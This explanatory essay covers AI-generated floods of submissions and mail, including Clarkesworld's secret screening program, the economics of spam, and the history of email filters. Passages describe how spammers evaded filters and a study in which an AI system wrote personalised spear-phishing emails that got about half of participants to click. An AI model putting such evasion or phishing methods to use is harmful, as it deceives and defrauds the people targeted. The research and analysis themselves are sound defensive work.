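# AI-Generated Floods and the Delegation of Gatekeeping to AI Filters

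## What does it mean to hand judgment to a filter?

Gatekeeping is deciding which submissions or messages reach the people they are meant for. Magazine editors do it, and so do the people who screen job applications, court filings, scientific papers and software bug reports. Many of these channels are open to anyone, and somebody reads and answers what comes in. The effort of writing used to limit the number of submissions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, producing a passable submission has taken almost no effort, and many institutions have put software between the sender and the reader.

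The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld faced the problem early. Neil Clarke founded it in 2006, and it had published 241 issues by its twentieth anniversary, according to Liptak's *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (2026). Anyone can submit a story. In 2025 the magazine received 14,805 from writers in 133 countries, according to Clarke's *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026), which leaves out the machine-written stories that got their senders banned. Clarke told Quartz that it usually received about 1,100 a month before the trouble began. By mid-February 2023, 38% of that month's submissions had ended in a ban for plagiarism or machine-written text, as Clarke reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023). The senders mostly wanted the fee the magazine pays for stories. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that chatbots let them make "quick, free, and easy content", which they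 had no hope of selling to him. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke closed submissions for the first time in the magazine's history, BuzzFeed News reported.

Clarke reopened submissions in March, with a program he wrote himself to check each new story. It moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that the magazine's first-round readers cannot open. Only Clarke reads that queue. In a May 2025 post, he explained that he bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. If the program has misplaced a story, he moves it back to the main queue, and the magazine has bought and published some of these. The mistake delays the author's story by a few hours to a couple of weeks. Clarke does not publish what the program looks for, because that would help the people he wants to keep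 out get past it, and he updates it regularly as their habits change.

The case suggests a more general worry, which has five links:

1. Generating a submission becomes cheap.
2. The volume exceeds what the people at the receiving end can read.
3. A filter takes the first decision.
4. Senders adapt, and the filter's owners make it more complex and more secret in reply.
5. Human oversight thins, until people answer for decisions they did not make and cannot explain.

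Any of these can be true without the next being true. At Clarkesworld, stories became easy to produce and too many arrived. The magazine now has a secret filter, though apparently not a complex one, since Clarke called it "rudimentary", according to Futurism. Oversight did not decrease. The queue of suspicious submissions has added substantially to Clarke's workload, and he wrote that he "would never trust an algorithm to make a final assessment".

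Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, and Nathan Sanders give a much broader account of the contest in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They start with Clarkesworld and find the same flood of AI-generated text at newspapers, courts, legislatures, academic journals and AI conferences. Some of these institutions temporarily stopped accepting submissions. Others responded with AI of their own, so both sides now use the same technology for opposite purposes and keep changing their methods.

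Schneier and Sanders do not regard all of this as damage. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to polish a letter or a job application, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. Chatbots give everyone that help. Schneier and Sanders judge a use of AI by who gains power from it. They think democracy benefits when a citizen uses AI to describe her own experience to a legislator, but they consider it fraud when a lobbyist uses AI to invent a thousand such citizens. They want institutions to adopt AI tools that help with the volume and limit the fraud, though they concede that "defensive AI will never achieve supremacy". They think it unlikely that any editor or technology will remain able to distinguish human from machine-written fiction, so magazines that want only human work will have to rely on authors they trust.

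Schneier and Sanders offer that last point as a forecast, without measurements. Later events lend it some support. Lesley Conner, the editor-in-chief of Apex Magazine, wrote in October 2026 that several publishers, including her own magazine, had admitted within a few weeks to publishing or nearly publishing an AI story. Her piece, *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, is mostly about how this affects editors' stamina, and a handful of admissions is too few to show how often detection fails. Schneier and Sanders also say little about who still supervises the defensive tools once an institution depends on them.

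### Two kinds of error

A filter is an automated system that scores incoming items and admits, ranks, diverts or blocks them. Its classifier uses an item's features, such as its wording or arrival time, to estimate which category the item belongs to. The classifier outputs only a score, so somebody also has to set a threshold, the score above which the filter acts against the item.

The filter can block or penalise a legitimate item (a false positive) or let an unwanted one through (a false negative). The scores of legitimate and unwanted items overlap, since some honest people write like chatbots and some chatbot output reads well. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more junk but also blocks or penalises more honest senders, and raising it does the reverse.

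Where to set the threshold depends on whether one would rather reject honest work or let AI text through, and editors disagree. One editor, writing in the speculative fiction magazine Strange Horizons, won't block a writer for using the lists or dashes common in chatbot text, and accepts that some cheats will get through. The editors of The New Atlantis, a journal of science and technology, ban all AI text, even grammar fixes, as Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026) reports. They also presume that anything that reads like AI is AI unless the author can prove otherwise. Both policies rely mainly on human readers, but the editors face the same tradeoff as a programmer setting a filter's threshold.

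Error rates are hard to learn because often nobody knows how an item should have been classified. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the Martello Journal apologizes for publishing work that its editors are now very confident a machine wrote. They found out from an anonymous email, and the contributor denies it. Clarke can count his false positives more easily than most, because he reads everything his program diverts. His false negatives are harder to count because they are mixed in with the real stories in the other queue.

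### What a flood does to a fixed filter

Even a filter whose accuracy never changes will do worse as the base rate, the share of incoming items that is unwanted, rises.

Take a filter that misses 1% of junk and blocks 1% of genuine items, and leave it alone while the junk increases.

| Genuine items arriving | Junk items arriving | Genuine let through | Junk let through | Genuine blocked | Junk blocked |
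|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 9,801 |

In the upper row, 99 of every 100 admitted items are genuine. In the lower row, only about half are, because more junk arrives while the number of genuine items and the filter's accuracy stay the same. In general, if G genuine and J junk items arrive, and the filter blocks a share f of the genuine items and misses a share m of the junk, the genuine fraction of what gets through is G(1 − f) / [G(1 − f) + Jm].

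To get back to 99 genuine items and 1 piece of junk, the filter can miss only one junk item in 9,900, a miss rate of about 0.01%. With the same classifier, this requires lowering the threshold for blocking, which usually produces more false positives. Suppose the share of genuine items blocked rises from 1% to 20%. Readers would then receive 80 genuine items and 1 piece of junk, nearly as clean as the original mix, but 20 honest senders would be blocked instead of one. A better classifier could avoid some of that loss, which is one reason filters under pressure tend to grow more complicated.

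The blocked pile also grows, and this may matter more for oversight. An editor who wants to rescue the one genuine item must look through 100 blocked items in the upper row and 9,802 in the lower row.

Clarkesworld is far from the lower row. In mid-2024, about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories it received each month were AI-generated (Post Alley, 2024), and at that proportion one determined person can still check everything the program diverts. The New Atlantis may be closer to the lower row. *Human authorship is becoming a premium product* (Neely, 2026) reports that the magazine's unsolicited submissions rose from fewer than ten in a typical month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026. If machines wrote everything above the old level, the base rate of AI-generated submissions would be close to nine in ten, but the editors report only that a growing share shows signs of AI use.

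The arithmetic also assumes a constant miss rate, but senders' behavior changes it. Clarke told Kotaku in 2023 that he suspected there were less obvious machine-written stories besides the crude ones, and that their number would inevitably grow. In January 2026 he described a quick shift from fully generated stories to partly generated ones. Those writers may have been trying to evade his program, or they may just have got used to working with a chatbot, but either way their stories are harder to classify.

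### How much the machine decides

Most delegation to a filter falls into one of four degrees. At the lowest, the filter sorts, as when a mail program puts newsletters under a separate tab and the owner can read both tabs. At the second, it advises, as when a phone shows "suspected spam" on an incoming call but still rings. At the third, it decides subject to appeal. A bank's system declines a card payment abroad, for example, and the customer releases it by answering a text message. At the highest, it decides with no usable appeal. For example, software rejects an online job application overnight, and the notice comes from an address that accepts no replies. An appeal that takes longer than the vacancy stays open isn't usable either.

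Clarkesworld's program sits at the bottom of this scale because Clarke routinely reads the second queue. If he stopped, the same program would move from the lowest degree of delegation to the highest with its code unchanged. The degree of delegation therefore depends on how people use a filter, and can't be determined from the software's specification alone. Similarly, a filter that only advises can in effect make the decisions if its reviewers are too busy to disagree with it.

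### Why the reasons are out of sight

A filter is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out the reasons for its decisions. Sometimes this is because of the model itself, since many current classifiers learn huge sets of numerical weights from examples rather than following written rules. When a phone fails to recognise its owner's face, for example, an engineer could not point to the line of code that caused the error.

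In other cases the rules might fit on a page, but their owner keeps them secret. Tax offices keep much of what prompts an audit secret. Clarke keeps the rules of his check secret because he doesn't want to coach spammers. In 2023 he gave a second reason, which was that some of the patterns he had seen, such as regional ones, could be used to smear legitimate authors.

Sometimes there is a reason, but nobody passes it on. People were getting form rejection letters like this long before computers. The editors of The New Atlantis have a policy that they owe no explanation when they doubt that an author wrote a piece.

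These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A hard-to-read model is a problem for researchers. Secret rules could be published immediately, though that would help people evade them, and giving explanations mostly takes staff time. Clarke understands his own check even though authors can't see how it works, whereas an editor who buys a commercial detector may understand its verdict no better than the author does. In 2023 Clarke thought such detectors were too error-prone, and too expensive for any short fiction magazine. He also noted that one of the companies selling them offered authors a tool for escaping detection.

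### Two rival explanations

Filters could spread for reasons that have little to do with a flood of junk. Institutions may automate to save money and use the flood as an excuse. If so, we would expect to see filters where submissions have hardly increased, and reviewers losing their jobs as the filters arrive. Alternatively, honest submissions may have increased because AI helps more people finish a story or an application. The gatekeeper's main problem would then be ranking good work, and detecting deception would be secondary.

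A wish to save money does not explain Clarkesworld's check on submissions. Clarke says the check is a pressure valve and was never meant to save time, and it has taken up a good deal of his. Growth in honest submissions is also a poor explanation. Excluding the banned machine-written stories, the magazine averaged 1,233 submissions a month in 2025, roughly 130 more than in 2024. Clarke found that the stories he regards as suspicious also increased by roughly 130 a month, so submissions he does not suspect barely grew. The 2024 average was also close to the 1,100 or so a month that he received before the flood.

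But "suspicious" is his judgment, and it includes stories he thinks a model translated. The magazine forbids such translations, so under its rules those writers are part of the problem. Schneier and Sanders would welcome the same help in a scientific paper if it were openly disclosed.

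## What makes flooding a channel pay, and what has AI changed?

People flood a channel when they expect to get more out of it than they put in. Researchers have measured what email spam costs to send, how much of it arrives and how many people buy. Comparable figures for machine-written stories or job applications are scarce, so spam is the best guide to what senders put in and get back.

### The sender's condition

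Suppose each message costs c to send. A share q of the messages gets past the filter to a reader (the pass rate), a share r of those readers buys something, and each sale brings a profit of m. (Here m is money. In the earlier formula it was the filter's miss rate, which a sender of junk experiences as q.) The average message then earns q·r·m, and sending pays when

q · r · m > c

The break-even pass rate is therefore c / (r · m). A sender might pay $30 per million messages, or $0.00003 each, sell to one in 25,000 of the people the messages reach, and make $50 on a sale. Each message that arrives then earns $0.002 on average, so the sender breaks even when 1.5% of the messages get through. A filter has to block more than 98.5% of the messages to make this business unprofitable.

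Suppose better text makes readers ten times as likely to buy. The break-even pass rate falls to 0.15%, so the filter has to block 99.85% of messages to keep the sender from profiting. If it blocked only 99%, a sender using the original text would lose money, but one using the better text would take in $200 for every $30 spent.

If sending one message is profitable, so is sending a million more, at least until the addresses run out or the filter learns to recognise the campaign. Senders also have overheads that don't depend on volume, such as programmers' pay. If these come to F, a campaign breaks even at F / (q·r·m − c) messages. With the first set of numbers, a pass rate of 3% and overheads of $3,000, that is 100 million messages. If the filter improves and lets through only 2%, the sender needs 300 million. A better filter can therefore lead senders to send more, until it is good enough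 to make sending unprofitable. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar effect, in which content filters had forced spammers to send even more.

Whether flooding seems worthwhile depends on what senders believe about their chances, and they can be wrong, as the people who sent chatbot stories to Clarkesworld were. A filter can't deter people who don't know how rarely they get past it, and they have little reason to find out when a submission takes only a few minutes.

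### What one botnet earned

Kanich and colleagues got their figures by intercepting real spam from the Storm botnet, a network of computers that malware had put under its operators' control. A few central servers issued the mailing orders, and relay machines passed them on to the infected computers that sent the mail. In spring 2008 the team ran eight of the relays and changed the web links in the orders that passed through, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the spammers' website. The team defended this as ethical because Storm would have sent the same people the same mail anyway. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy took no money, so the team counted each visit to its purchase page as a sale.

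Over 26 days, Storm sent 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements on these altered orders. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, just under a quarter. The rest failed for reasons such as invalid addresses and servers that refused mail from blacklisted machines. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, in all but one case a male-enhancement product. Their orders came to $2,731.88. There was one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent, or about one for every 3 million accepted.

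Kanich and colleagues couldn't measure the pass rate because they couldn't see other people's inboxes, but they added test accounts of their own to Storm's address lists. Gmail let 0.007% of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo let in 0.002% and Hotmail none, while a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let in 0.13%. If every recipient had been as well protected as the Gmail accounts, only about 24,000 of the advertisements would have reached an inbox, and more than four in ten of those would have had to produce a visit to account for the visits recorded, which is hard to believe of pill advertisements. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or had looked in their junk folders. The team also found many mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. The q in the sender's condition is an average over everyone on the address list, so badly defended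 systems can keep a campaign profitable for the spammer and a nuisance for everybody else.

Storm's pharmacy spam brought in about $8 in sales per million messages, or about $4 for a spammer earning the usual commission of roughly half. Hiring a botnet cost a little under $80 per million, so a spammer who hired one would have spent about twenty times what the campaign earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the campaign for themselves, partly because the pharmacy mail and the mail that spread the malware went to much the same mix of addresses. Sending another million messages cost the owners almost nothing, and the team guessed that the owners' main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the pharmacy's total sales at around $7,000 a day.

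Storm's spam succeeded far more often when it asked for no money. Two other campaigns sent about 124 million messages offering a free program disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard, and 541 recipients ran it. That success rate is over fifty times the pharmacy's. In the real campaigns, each success added a computer to the botnet, which kept the cost of sending low.

Twenty-eight sales in one campaign are a weak basis for generalising, and Kanich and colleagues strongly warn other researchers against using their rates in any other context. But the study does establish that a business can survive on success rates that would bankrupt any ordinary advertiser.

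### What spam cost everyone else

Kanich and colleagues cite estimates that postal advertising cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand pieces and that about 2% of recipients responded. Spammers for hire charged 8 cents per thousand messages, at least 3,000 times less. Legitimate commercial mailers charged roughly ten times the spammers' price, still far below postal rates. At postal prices, an advertiser has to consider who might want the product, but spam costs so little that a spammer has no such reason to leave anyone out.

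The cost of flooding a channel falls on the recipients rather than the senders. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. They put spam's externality ratio, the harm to outsiders for each dollar an activity brings in, at around 100 to 1. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes their list of harms, which includes important messages lost in the junk folder and servers with more than five times the capacity email would otherwise need.

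Most of the $20 billion is the value of the time people spend deleting spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British website about unsolicited post, reconstructed the calculation. Of 90 billion spam messages a day, 1.2% reach an inbox, a figure Rao and Reiley call an educated guess. Assuming each takes five seconds to delete and an hour of the recipient's time is worth $25, the total is $13.7 billion a year. Anti-spam technology adds $6.5 billion.

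Two of the inputs are uncertain. The 1.2% is a guess, and the most permissive filter that Kanich and colleagues tested let in only 0.13% of Storm's pharmacy mail, about a ninth as much. Many mail systems had weaker protection, so the true average could lie between the two figures. The five seconds may also be too high, since an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference asked around and found that one second was more typical, according to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). The table shows the result of each change, with the $6.5 billion for technology and the $200 million in revenue held constant.

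| Share of spam reaching inboxes | Seconds to delete one | Cost of users' time | Total cost | Cost per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 5 | $13.7bn | $20.2bn | $101 |
| 1.2% | 1 | $2.7bn | $9.2bn | $46 |
| 0.13% | 5 | $1.5bn | $8.0bn | $40 |
| 0.13% | 1 | $0.3bn | $6.8bn | $34 |

Even in the last row, the cost of the technology alone keeps the ratio above 30 to 1. But that cost is a consultancy's rough estimate, and Digitopoly points out that part of the money is income for security firms. Reiley and Rao's working paper *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts the ratio for spam at three times that for car theft. On the lower rows of the table, the ratios for spam and car theft would be about equal.

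Stop Junk Mail also objects that the calculation assigns the cost of the whole world's spam to Americans and assumes that people would otherwise have spent the lost time earning money. By its count, the average American internet user lost 22 seconds a day, worth 15 cents. The first objection concerns who bears the cost, and the total would stand if other people's time were worth as much as Americans'. The second is harder to answer, although an office worker may lose more to an interruption than the seconds it takes.

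Rao and Reiley estimate that without filters, users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They do not mean this literally, since few people would keep using email under those conditions. Digitopoly treats the $8 billion to $20 billion as the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone, and raises the question of whether that is worth paying for when people could use closed circles of contacts instead.

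Senders' costs can rise or fall quickly. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post by an editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley, quotes two of their examples. When Microsoft and its partners took down the Rustock botnet in March 2011, global spam fell by a third. Spammers got past CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that website visitors must type to prove they are human, by hiring people to solve them. The advertised wage for this work fell from nearly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

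### Who writes the spam now?

AI can change the sender's condition in three ways. It can make messages cheaper to produce, which lowers c. It can make them more persuasive, which raises r. And it can tailor each message to its recipient at little cost, which may raise r further and lets a sender pursue larger sums. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks measured how much malicious email AI writes. They had hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda had caught, but no record of which ones AI had written, so they used the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People wrote almost all email before that date, so a detector that labels an older message as AI-generated is almost certainly wrong. The team ran three detectors on the older messages to learn how often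 each wrongly flagged human writing, and on emails it had generated with AI to learn how often each missed AI writing. All three showed a steady rise in AI text after the launch. Using the most precise detector, the team estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get money or information out of a firm.

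The senders mostly used AI to correct their language and to produce several versions of the same message. Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that lead author Wei Hao said attackers were improving the quality of their emails but had not changed their strategies. Hao expected this to make spam harder to detect and possibly more convincing, but the 51% figure doesn't measure either. It covers only mail that Barracuda caught, so if AI text gets past filters more easily, the true share is higher. Also, if people have picked up chatbot habits in their own writing, a detector calibrated on mail from before 2022 will now mistake more human-written mail for AI text.

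The arithmetic helps explain why spammers use AI in this modest way. Storm already varied each message automatically, with templates and word lists, and delivered it for less than a hundredth of a cent, so AI could cut very little from the cost. Using AI to polish a template adds almost nothing to the cost per message, so even a small rise in r is nearly free.

Cheaper writing should matter more where templates never worked, as with short stories. Email fraud volumes show no obvious break. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing attacks, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks for April to June 2026, 10.1% more than in the previous quarter. June had 425,808, the most since April 2023 but still well below that month's 597,789, recorded when ChatGPT was less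 than half a year old. However, APWG counts fraudulent websites, not messages, and does not record whether AI wrote anything. Filters also make its count less complete, because mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to APWG.

### Persuasion and personal targeting

There is small-scale experimental evidence that AI can make messages more persuasive. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) studied phishing emails tailored to one person. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Of those who received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received emails written by human experts. An AI system that looked up each person's public information and wrote the email without help also got 54% to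 click, and 56% when a human checked and corrected its work.

With about 25 people in each group, a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 71%. The gap between the scam emails and the rest is too large to be chance, but the study could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the experts. A formatting error also gave the experts an advantage by expanding the links in 11 of their 24 emails. Of the people who got those 11, 72% clicked, compared with around 38% of the other 13. The experiment stopped at the click, which is several steps short of a loss.

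The experiment doesn't separate the effect of good writing from that of personal targeting, since the ordinary scam emails had neither. The participants' explanations give a little evidence about each. In both AI groups, about 40% of those who answered said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group and nobody in the ordinary scam group. The experts' emails were only partly personal, because they were about a project meant to interest people in many fields. Participants trusted the presentation of the AI's emails and the experts' emails equally.

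The cost of targeting has changed most. Heiding and colleagues repeated the AI's work by hand for four people and needed about 34 minutes per person. At Rao and Reiley's rate of $25 an hour, that costs about $14, compared with about four cents for the AI. If a successful fraud brought in $50, a hand-written email would have to succeed more than one time in four to cover its cost, and the AI's email only once in 1,250. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. That estimate is much less certain than the fall in cost, because their model combines the click rates and times they measured with assumed values for other quantities.

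Four cents is still 500 times what Storm's delivery would have cost on the open market, so AI has not made it worthwhile to write a personal letter to every possible buyer of pills. At the other extreme, fraudsters seeking large sums could already afford human labour. APWG reports that business email compromise attacks asking for a wire transfer sought $61,732 on average in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, $14 of work per attempt pays for itself if about one attempt in 4,400 succeeds. This may be one reason the AI share was lower for this fraud than for spam. AI has probably increased the risk most for people between these extremes, who had too little money to justify half an hour of a criminal's time.

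Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97.25% of the phishing and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail, far too much for any mail provider, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The results also depended heavily on the model. With the same threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 15% of the AI emails that had gone to the participants, while Claude caught all of them. Claude's detection rate was lowest, at 81%, on everyday phishing from public databases.

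All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them. In the study's one comparison over time, the researchers judged that 25% of AI phishing emails needed no changes in 2023 and 71% needed none a year later, which suggests the writing improved quickly. Newer models should be better at both writing and detecting such emails, but these tests can't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

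### Machine-written mail that people want

A lot of honest mail also comes from machines. Personal agents are AI programs that act for their owners through the owners' accounts. They now send ordinary email, for instance to ask a plumber for a quote or move an appointment. Other people write their own messages and have a chatbot tidy them up.

This makes machine authorship a less useful clue for filters. Suppose 100 junk messages and 100 wanted ones arrive, and machines wrote 51 of the junk messages. If people wrote all the wanted ones, a filter could block every machine-written message and remove about half the junk without losing any wanted mail. If machines also wrote 20 of the wanted messages, 28% of the messages that filter blocked would be legitimate. In their tests, Heiding and colleagues asked the models separately how suspicious an email was and how likely it was that an AI had written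 it.

A magazine that wants only human work can still reject a story because a machine wrote it, but a mail provider has to judge the sender's intent or past behavior. Even then, some of the flood will come from honest senders. For example, someone who used to write to three plumbers can have an AI agent write to 40, and the 39 who don't get the job will have replied for nothing.

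## How did machines come to decide which email arrives?

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982, when the network mostly linked universities, laboratories and military sites. It lets any computer connect to any mail server and deliver a message for someone there, so a stranger can write without anyone's permission. The sending computer also supplies the sender's address, which SMTP doesn't verify, making it easy to pose as somebody else.

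In *Stopping Spam*, Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite trace junk email to 1978, when a marketing representative at the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Junk grew from roughly a tenth of all email in 1998 to more than two thirds by the mid-2000s, when they were writing.

Mail providers tried one defence after another, and spammers adapted to each. Most of these defences also took some decision away from the people who used to make it.

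### Lists and rules written by hand

The people who ran mail servers began by noting which machines sent junk and refusing mail from them. They identified each machine by its IP address, the numerical address a server sees as soon as another machine connects, because a spammer can invent a name much more easily than an IP address. Administrators shared their lists of bad addresses, known as blocklists, so a machine caught sending junk to one server was soon blocked by many others. A person decided on each entry and could explain what the machine had done. The recipients had no say in these decisions and normally never learned that someone had tried to write to them. Spammers moved to new addresses, and innocent senders sometimes inherited the old ones while they were still blocked.

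Other defences tried to recognise junk by its text. By the late 1990s people could buy programs that let them write their own rules, such as discarding any message with "free money" in the subject line. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, doubted that most users could write good rules or would keep repairing them as the junk changed. They also objected that a rule gives only a yes or a no, so users cannot require the filter to be more certain before it discards a message. Graham (2002), a programmer, describes in *A Plan for Spam* how he spent six months on such rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of the mail he wanted.

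### Counting words

Sahami and colleagues had a program learn from examples instead. The program took mail that someone had already sorted into junk and legitimate, counted how many messages of each kind contained a given word, and used the counts to estimate the chance that a new message was junk. This method, called naive Bayes, applies an eighteenth-century theorem for revising a probability given new evidence.

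Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam. Before the filter examines a message, the odds that it is spam are 1:1. The message contains one word that is 40 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, which gives the word a likelihood ratio of 40. Another word in it is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so its ratio is 0.1. The filter multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

odds of spam = 1 × 40 × 0.1 = 4

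Odds of 4:1 mean a chance of four in five, or 80%.

The starting odds matter as much as the words. If nine in ten incoming messages are spam, the odds for the same message start at 9:1 and end at 36:1, which is a 97% chance that it is spam. A filter with a 90% threshold would deliver the message in the first case and block it in this one. During a flood, an honest sender's email can therefore be blocked because of what other people send.

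The method is naive because it treats every word as separate evidence. If two words with a ratio of 40 nearly always occur together, the second adds almost no evidence, but the filter still multiplies by 40 twice and gets 1,600:1. Sahami and colleagues did not think their probabilities were very accurate, and they classed a message as junk only if its probability exceeded 99.9%. That is odds of 999:1, the right threshold for someone who considers losing one message as bad as receiving 999 pieces of junk. Graham used 90%, or 9:1, and thought that for most users a lost message was about ten times as bad as a delivered spam. Few of his messages scored near the threshold.

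Sahami and colleagues tested a filter on one user's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. They decided that the user would have lost nothing significant, since one of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment and the others were stories from a news service. But the user had classed all three as legitimate, and at that rate of error someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about six a week.

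Even this early filter used more than a message's text. In a separate test on 251 stored messages, the researchers added about 35 telling phrases and some 20 other clues, such as the hour of arrival and whether the sender's address belonged to a university. With these additions, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk, up from 94.3%, and blocked no legitimate messages.

Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and as many legitimate ones, and scored each new message on the fifteen words that best indicated whether it was spam. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham says he learned of the 1998 research only afterwards and wondered why nobody was using it. The better of two filters presented in 1998 caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, while Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03%. These results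 are only loosely comparable because each filter worked on a different collection of mail.

Graham's filter also found clues he would never have thought of, such as the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. He could still see which words produced a score, so he could have told a sender which word had got an email blocked. One unusual spam scored 90.27%, barely over his threshold. The words "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each indicated a 99% chance of spam, while "shortest", "sorry" and several others pointed the other way. Without "madam", the other fourteen words would have given the email a score of about 9%.

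Graham gave up his rules mainly because counting worked better on the spam he already had and because reading thousands of spams was "kind of demoralizing". Part of the move to machines would therefore probably have happened even if spammers had never changed their methods. People stopped choosing which features of a message counted against it, but they still decided what was spam when they sorted the examples.

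Spammers adapted once such filters were common. They avoided the most obvious words and added innocent ones. In 2003, about 5% of spam sent to Hotmail used web-page codes to disguise its letters. Filters learned to spot this, and by 2004 the trick had vanished. Over the same period, another trick, breaking up words with invisible comments, grew from 7% to 15% of Hotmail's spam because it was harder to detect. It is less clear that spammers got better at evading filters overall. Researchers who tested old and new filters on old and new mail found that the filters performed about equally well on mail of any age, although they did much better when trained on recent mail. Spammers may just have been rotating their methods.

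### When there are thousands of features

Large providers replaced naive Bayes with methods that adjust the weights of all the features together. The new methods let through about half as much spam, but a filter could now contain hundreds of thousands of weights.

Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the two words in the example contribute about +3.7 and −2.3. These add up to 1.4, which converts back to odds of 4:1. A larger filter may just add more numbers.

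Explaining the result to a blocked sender becomes much harder, though. If 2,000 features of a message each add 0.005 to its score, the total is 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000:1, and the filter blocks the message. Removing any one feature lowers the odds by only half a percent, so no single feature explains the decision. The sender could receive an accurate list of all 2,000 and still not know what to change.

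The individual numbers also become harder to interpret. In naive Bayes, a ratio of 40 means that a word is 40 times as common in spam as in legitimate email. When a program adjusts all the weights together, each word's weight depends on which other words are in the model. Many features aren't words. *The War Against Spam*, an undated paper by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, mentions the possibility of a separate feature for every short sequence in a message, across many languages. Neural networks combine features in many layers, so the same feature can count as evidence of spam in one message and against it in another.

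Taylor and colleagues wanted to be able to explain concisely why any given message was marked as spam, partly to find faults and partly to earn trust. They gave an early type of neural network as an example of a classifier that doesn't allow this. They also wanted to make the filter hard for spammers to reverse engineer. These aims conflict, because withholding information from spammers also makes it harder for recipients to check the filter. For example, listing the messages in a user's spam folder by score would encourage people to look for mistakes. But spammers regularly send test messages to their own accounts, and the order would show them how close they were to getting through. The same objection applied to showing scores to people who download their mail into another program.

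### What users' votes decide

Graham wanted everyone to have their own filter, trained through two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. His legitimate mail often mentioned the programming language Lisp and his spam never did, so the word worked almost like a password. Spammers would also find it hard to write a message that would get past millions of different filters.

The large providers mostly pooled their users' judgments instead. Microsoft's first filter learned from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then went many months without an update. That was far too slow once spammers began to adapt, and within a few years Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Gmail gave everyone "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Pooling lets complaints from the first people to receive a new kind of spam protect everyone else, but it also means a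 person's mail can land in the spam folder because strangers disliked something similar. Taylor and colleagues defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, and noted that this makes bulk mail hard to classify, since some users want a given newsletter and others don't.

The votes are also incomplete. People who vote mostly do so when the filter has made a mistake. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a carelessly designed system will count everyone else's silence as approval and learn to classify the spam as legitimate. The evidence about false positives is worse, because many users hardly ever look in their spam folders. At Clarkesworld, by contrast, Clarke reads everything his program diverts.

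Graham also saw that as a filter improves, people stop checking what it catches, so each remaining false positive becomes more dangerous because nobody is likely to find it. For people who never open their spam folder, the filter's decisions are in effect final. An accurate filter can lead people to stop checking as easily as a large volume of spam can.

### Blocklists that update themselves

Blocklists work well against spammers with only a few machines. Botnets such as Storm let spammers send from huge numbers of ordinary people's computers, which specialists infected and rented out, in one case for $3 per computer per month. Most blocklists updated hourly, so a spammer with enough bandwidth could send tens of millions of messages from one IP address before the block took effect, then switch to another.

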